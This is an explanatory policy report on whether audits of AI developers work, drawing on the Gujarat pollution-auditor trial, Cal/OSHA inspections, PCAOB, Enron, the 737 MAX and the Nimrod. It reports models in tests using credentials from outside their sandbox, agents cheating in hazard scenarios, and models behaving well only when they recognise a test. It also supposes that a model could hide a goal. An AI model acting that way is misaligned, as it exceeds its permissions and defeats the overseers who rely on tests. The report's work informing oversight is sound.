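A company may comply with a rule because it was already doing what the rule requires. Signatories of the EU's Code scored slightly higher than other companies in the study by Wan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Signing may have made these companies more open, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

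The transparency index offers better evidence that scrutiny can change conduct, though voluntary scrutiny seems to depend on companies' cooperation. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to report on their practices, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. They probably wouldn't all have published it that year without the request. The gain didn't last, as several important companies submitted no report in 2025 and the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

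Laws have changed what companies write. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework that closely follows the wording of SB 53. This framework includes a list of changes, which the law doesn't require, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

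Over the same period, the four largest American developers weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the index's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Competition and the new risk of fines for broken promises may both have contributed.

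### Differences between models

Some recent models behave much better in tests than earlier ones. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on an Anthropic test that places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

This is a large improvement, but it can't be credited to an audit. Anthropic had investigated Mythos 5's recklessness and added more alignment training while METR and the UK's AISI were examining the same model. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without their examinations. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and knew which faults it most needed to fix.

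Evaluation awareness could also account for some of the drop. Suppose Mythos 5.2 were just as inclined to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5, but always behaved well when it recognised a test. If it recognised 92% of the scenarios, it would score 3.1%, because 39% of the remaining 8% is 3.1%. AISI's awareness figure for a pre-release version was 96%, so awareness alone could in principle produce the entire drop. That is an extreme reading, because AISI also counted cases in which the model only considered that it might be in a test. Better training probably explains much of the drop, but the test can't show how much.

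Comparisons between developers have similar problems. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The table lists some of the tracker's results next to the developers' grades in the AI Safety Index, which the institute published before most of these models came out.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's grade |
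|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | C |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | C |

Both Gemini models came from Google, which has one safety framework, but one cheated almost eight times as often as the other and had the worst result in the table. The difference must come mainly from something that varies between models, such as their size, training or age. The table therefore doesn't show that companies with better safety practices produce models that cheat less, although the results down to Grok 4.7 fit that pattern. A different set of 25 scenarios might also change the order at the top, where the rates are low.

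Counting real incidents would avoid relying on artificial tests but introduce another bias, because the count depends on how carefully each company searches. A company that lets auditors read its logs will probably find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only by searching old records. If audits led every company to search carefully, the number of known incidents could rise even as the actual number fell.

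### Studies that could isolate an effect

To learn what audits achieve, researchers need to compare audited companies with similar ones that haven't been audited yet. A law could make this possible by starting audits on different dates for different companies. Researchers would then compare the change in behaviour at the companies audited first with the change over the same months at those still waiting. Industry-wide changes, such as a new training method, would appear in both groups and largely cancel out. Illinois's audits will begin on the same date for every existing large developer, so researchers won't be able to make this comparison within the state.

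The order in which companies are audited should be random, because those that volunteer to go first may already be the most careful. Even then, there are so few frontier developers that chance is hard to rule out. With six companies, there are 20 ways to choose the three that go first. If audits had no effect, the chance that those three would improve the most is 1 in 20, or 5%, so the clearest possible result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. With eight companies, four of which go first, the chance is 1 in 70. Companies that know their turn is coming might also improve early, which would hide part of the effect.

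Far more companies deploy AI agents than develop the underlying models, so a trial of audits among deployers could give a firmer answer. Since many of them use the same few models, the auditors would check what each company controls, such as the agent's permissions, the monitoring of its work and the passwords it can access. Suppose agents seriously exceed their permissions at 10% of companies each year, and audits halve that rate. A trial with about 430 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the problem occurred at only 0.1% of companies, the trial would need about 47,000 in each group for the same chance.

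Even a large trial could therefore measure only fairly common failures. Its results would apply to catastrophes only if the same weaknesses cause both common failures and catastrophes. That is plausible for careless permissions and poor monitoring, but much less so for a model that hides a goal and waits for a rare opportunity.

Whatever the design, researchers should publish in advance which behaviours they will count, over what period and how. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the one that improved. Both groups should run the same monitoring software, so that audited companies don't seem worse just because they were watched more closely. The people judging incidents should not know which companies had an audit or work for the auditors. Decoys placed in ordinary work, such as a password the agent has no reason to use, would give both groups the same opportunities to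 fail.

Researchers could also randomise how deeply new models are audited. Every model would get the standard audit, and half would get a deeper one with access to training records and staff. Six months later, a separate team would spend the same effort looking for serious faults in each model. Differences between companies would matter less because most developers would have models in both groups. The trial could measure what deeper access adds without leaving any model unaudited, though a regulator would probably want to exclude models it already had reason to consider dangerous.

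## Evidence from other industries on audits and inspections

Researchers have run trials of this kind on factories, but not yet on AI developers. One tested the arrangement Illinois chose for frontier AI, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of the factories most likely to pollute. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. Some safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

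The factories, the auditors and the pollution control board agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) noted that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

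With the board's help, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

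Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that still chose and paid their own auditors.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports that a plant was within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

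Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but rechecks found that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

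Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

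Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

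The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that linking pay to accuracy mattered on its own. They also argued that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe, and an auditor known for leniency would still win more clients if assignment weren't random.

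Gujarat adopted only some of these changes. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. As of 2019, however, officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending experts to recheck the readings on site. The trial can't show whether this cheaper version works.

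India has since extended random assignment to the whole country. Its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) leave fees to later guidelines. Two clauses still refer to audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems to conflict with the rule on random assignment.

### Why extra inspections did less

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat, which overlapped with the first. They doubled the rate at which the board inspected some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

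The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the board chose. When it chose, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

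Suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute so heavily that the board would punish them if it knew. Twenty random inspections would reach about two of them. If the board instead inspects 20 plants it suspects, and 30% of those suspicions are correct, it reaches six. The board can therefore do better than chance without being very well informed, and Gujarat's board was not very well informed. The researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

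Assigning auditors at random helped in one experiment because plants could no longer pick lenient ones. In the other experiment, plants were chosen at random for extra inspections, which didn't help because the selection ignored what inspectors knew about which plants were dirty. The audit reform also gave the board more accurate readings from plants it was prepared to punish, while many of the extra inspections went to plants it would have left alone.

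### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have selected but didn't. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. Levine (2012) summarised the results for Congress in testimony with the same title as the paper.

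Without random selection, inspections can appear to work even if they do nothing. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway. Inspections can also appear to increase injuries, because inspectors often require companies to keep better records. In the late 1980s, reported injuries at very large American factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. The California researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims instead of using companies' injury logs. Counts of AI incidents can also rise because of better record-keeping.

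The finding of "no detectable job loss" is weaker than it sounds. The study's best estimate was that inspections had almost no effect on sales, but the data were compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise. The estimates for jobs and payroll were more precise and showed no sign of serious harm. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and it couldn't measure whether the threat of an inspection made other firms safer.

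Neither research team tested why random inspections had so much more effect in California than in Gujarat. One plausible reason is that many workplace hazards are cheap to fix once an inspector points them out, so a firm may fix them even without a large fine. Treating wastewater costs more, and most polluters in Gujarat already knew they were polluting.

Levine also warned Congress about judging voluntary programmes by their members. The federal regulator had reported that firms in one such programme had far fewer injuries than their industry's average, but the programme admitted and kept only firms with below-average injury rates.

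### What makes auditors report more

In US accounting, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Enron scandal a public board has inspected the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues note that these inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking, but this doesn't show that inspection improves audits.

A natural experiment offers better evidence. Some foreign governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also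 showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it is consistent with the Gujarat researchers' view that rechecking matters.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when they had audited the factory before, and when they had less training or experience. All-male teams also reported fewer. The researchers did not assign the auditors, so some of these differences may reflect which auditors went to which factories.

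The finding about returning auditors is a reason to rotate embedded evaluators between AI companies. However, Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments of more than a year might suit financial auditors, because they must first learn a client's books.

### Enron, the 737 MAX and the Nimrod

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was auditing work it had helped to design. The problem was how Andersen earned its money, since a critical audit could have cost it more than twice its audit fee if Enron also withdrew the consulting work. The Illinois act may not rule out a similar arrangement.

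Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees representing the regulator reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

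The Boeing employees who worked on certification had the inside knowledge that outside AI auditors struggle to get. But their managers wanted the aircraft certified on schedule and often overruled them, and the regulator had become too dependent on Boeing to correct this. In 2020, Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. An AI company whose safety team reports to the executives planning a launch has a similar weakness, however skilled the team is.

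In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had largely prepared the aircraft's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports.

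The fault in the Nimrod safety case was its reasoning, which started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, and nobody with the authority to object examined the argument. Changing who paid the adviser, QinetiQ, might not have helped, since it had been hired by the ministry rather than by BAE. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are much better, because METR read the arguments closely and rejected some of them. But when METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it also relied partly on weeks of uneventful public use. The Nimrod had decades of such evidence, and its design still contained a hazard that could start a fire in the right circumstances.

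### What carries over to AI

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because a second team could return to the same chimney, use the same method and compare the two numbers. Some parts of an AI audit could be rechecked in the same way. If an auditor reports that Heron, the imaginary coding agent, has no administrator rights, another team can check the permissions a week later. The company would have to preserve the version that the auditor examined, because otherwise neither team could tell whether a different result came from an auditor's error or from an update to Heron.

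An auditor's judgment about catastrophic risk can't be checked against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a second team may be no better than the first at finding a model's hidden goal. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) that might help, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have specialists plant faults in some of the models an auditor examines, then base the auditor's pay or licence on how many it finds. This would discourage carelessness, but it would mainly reward finding the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

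Factories can also change their behaviour for an inspector. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Unannounced rechecks help because a factory's managers don't know when to prepare. Unannounced tests of an AI model help much less if the model can recognise a test from its content, since they may look as artificial as scheduled ones.

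Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to AI than the factories. Their software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. This favours monitoring AI models during real work over adding more simulated tests, although monitoring has limits.

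The Gujarat auditors also had a definite standard to apply. The limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an auditor who reported a false figure was lying or careless. AI auditors often have to decide whether safeguards are "adequate" or a risk is "low", and two honest experts may disagree. Better incentives can make auditors report what they find, but they don't provide a method for judging adequacy or risk. They would probably help most on questions with clear answers, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or kept complete logs.

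A numerical standard gives companies a reason to report results just below it. In Gujarat, the researchers could see this because hundreds of readings clustered under the limit. With AI, there may be only one reading, and readers can't tell from a single figure just below a threshold, like Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up, whether it is biased.

The small number of developers makes some of these reforms harder to copy. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 firms audited plants in the sample, so the researchers had plenty to assign at random. If only two organisations can audit a frontier developer, random assignment still gives a company an even chance of getting the one it prefers. Each client also matters more to the auditor. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, so it has a strong reason not to offend any of them. A common pool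 would reduce this pressure, provided that developers couldn't withdraw their contributions or veto an auditor.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Gujarat trial as one of the few pieces of evidence on other ways of paying auditors, but they want more research before recommending a particular payment model for AI. The trial still gives legislators good reason to doubt that restrictions on conflicts of interest are enough when the company chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat already had such safeguards when 29% of its readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

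Because there are few developers, a regulator can inspect all of them. It still has to decide where to look within each company, and the second Gujarat experiment suggests that informed choices work better than random ones. Inspectors could start with the agents that have the widest permissions, the teams with unexplained gaps in their logs, and the models that needed the most attempts to pass their safety tests. They should also check some other systems at random, in case the worst problem is somewhere they had no reason to suspect.
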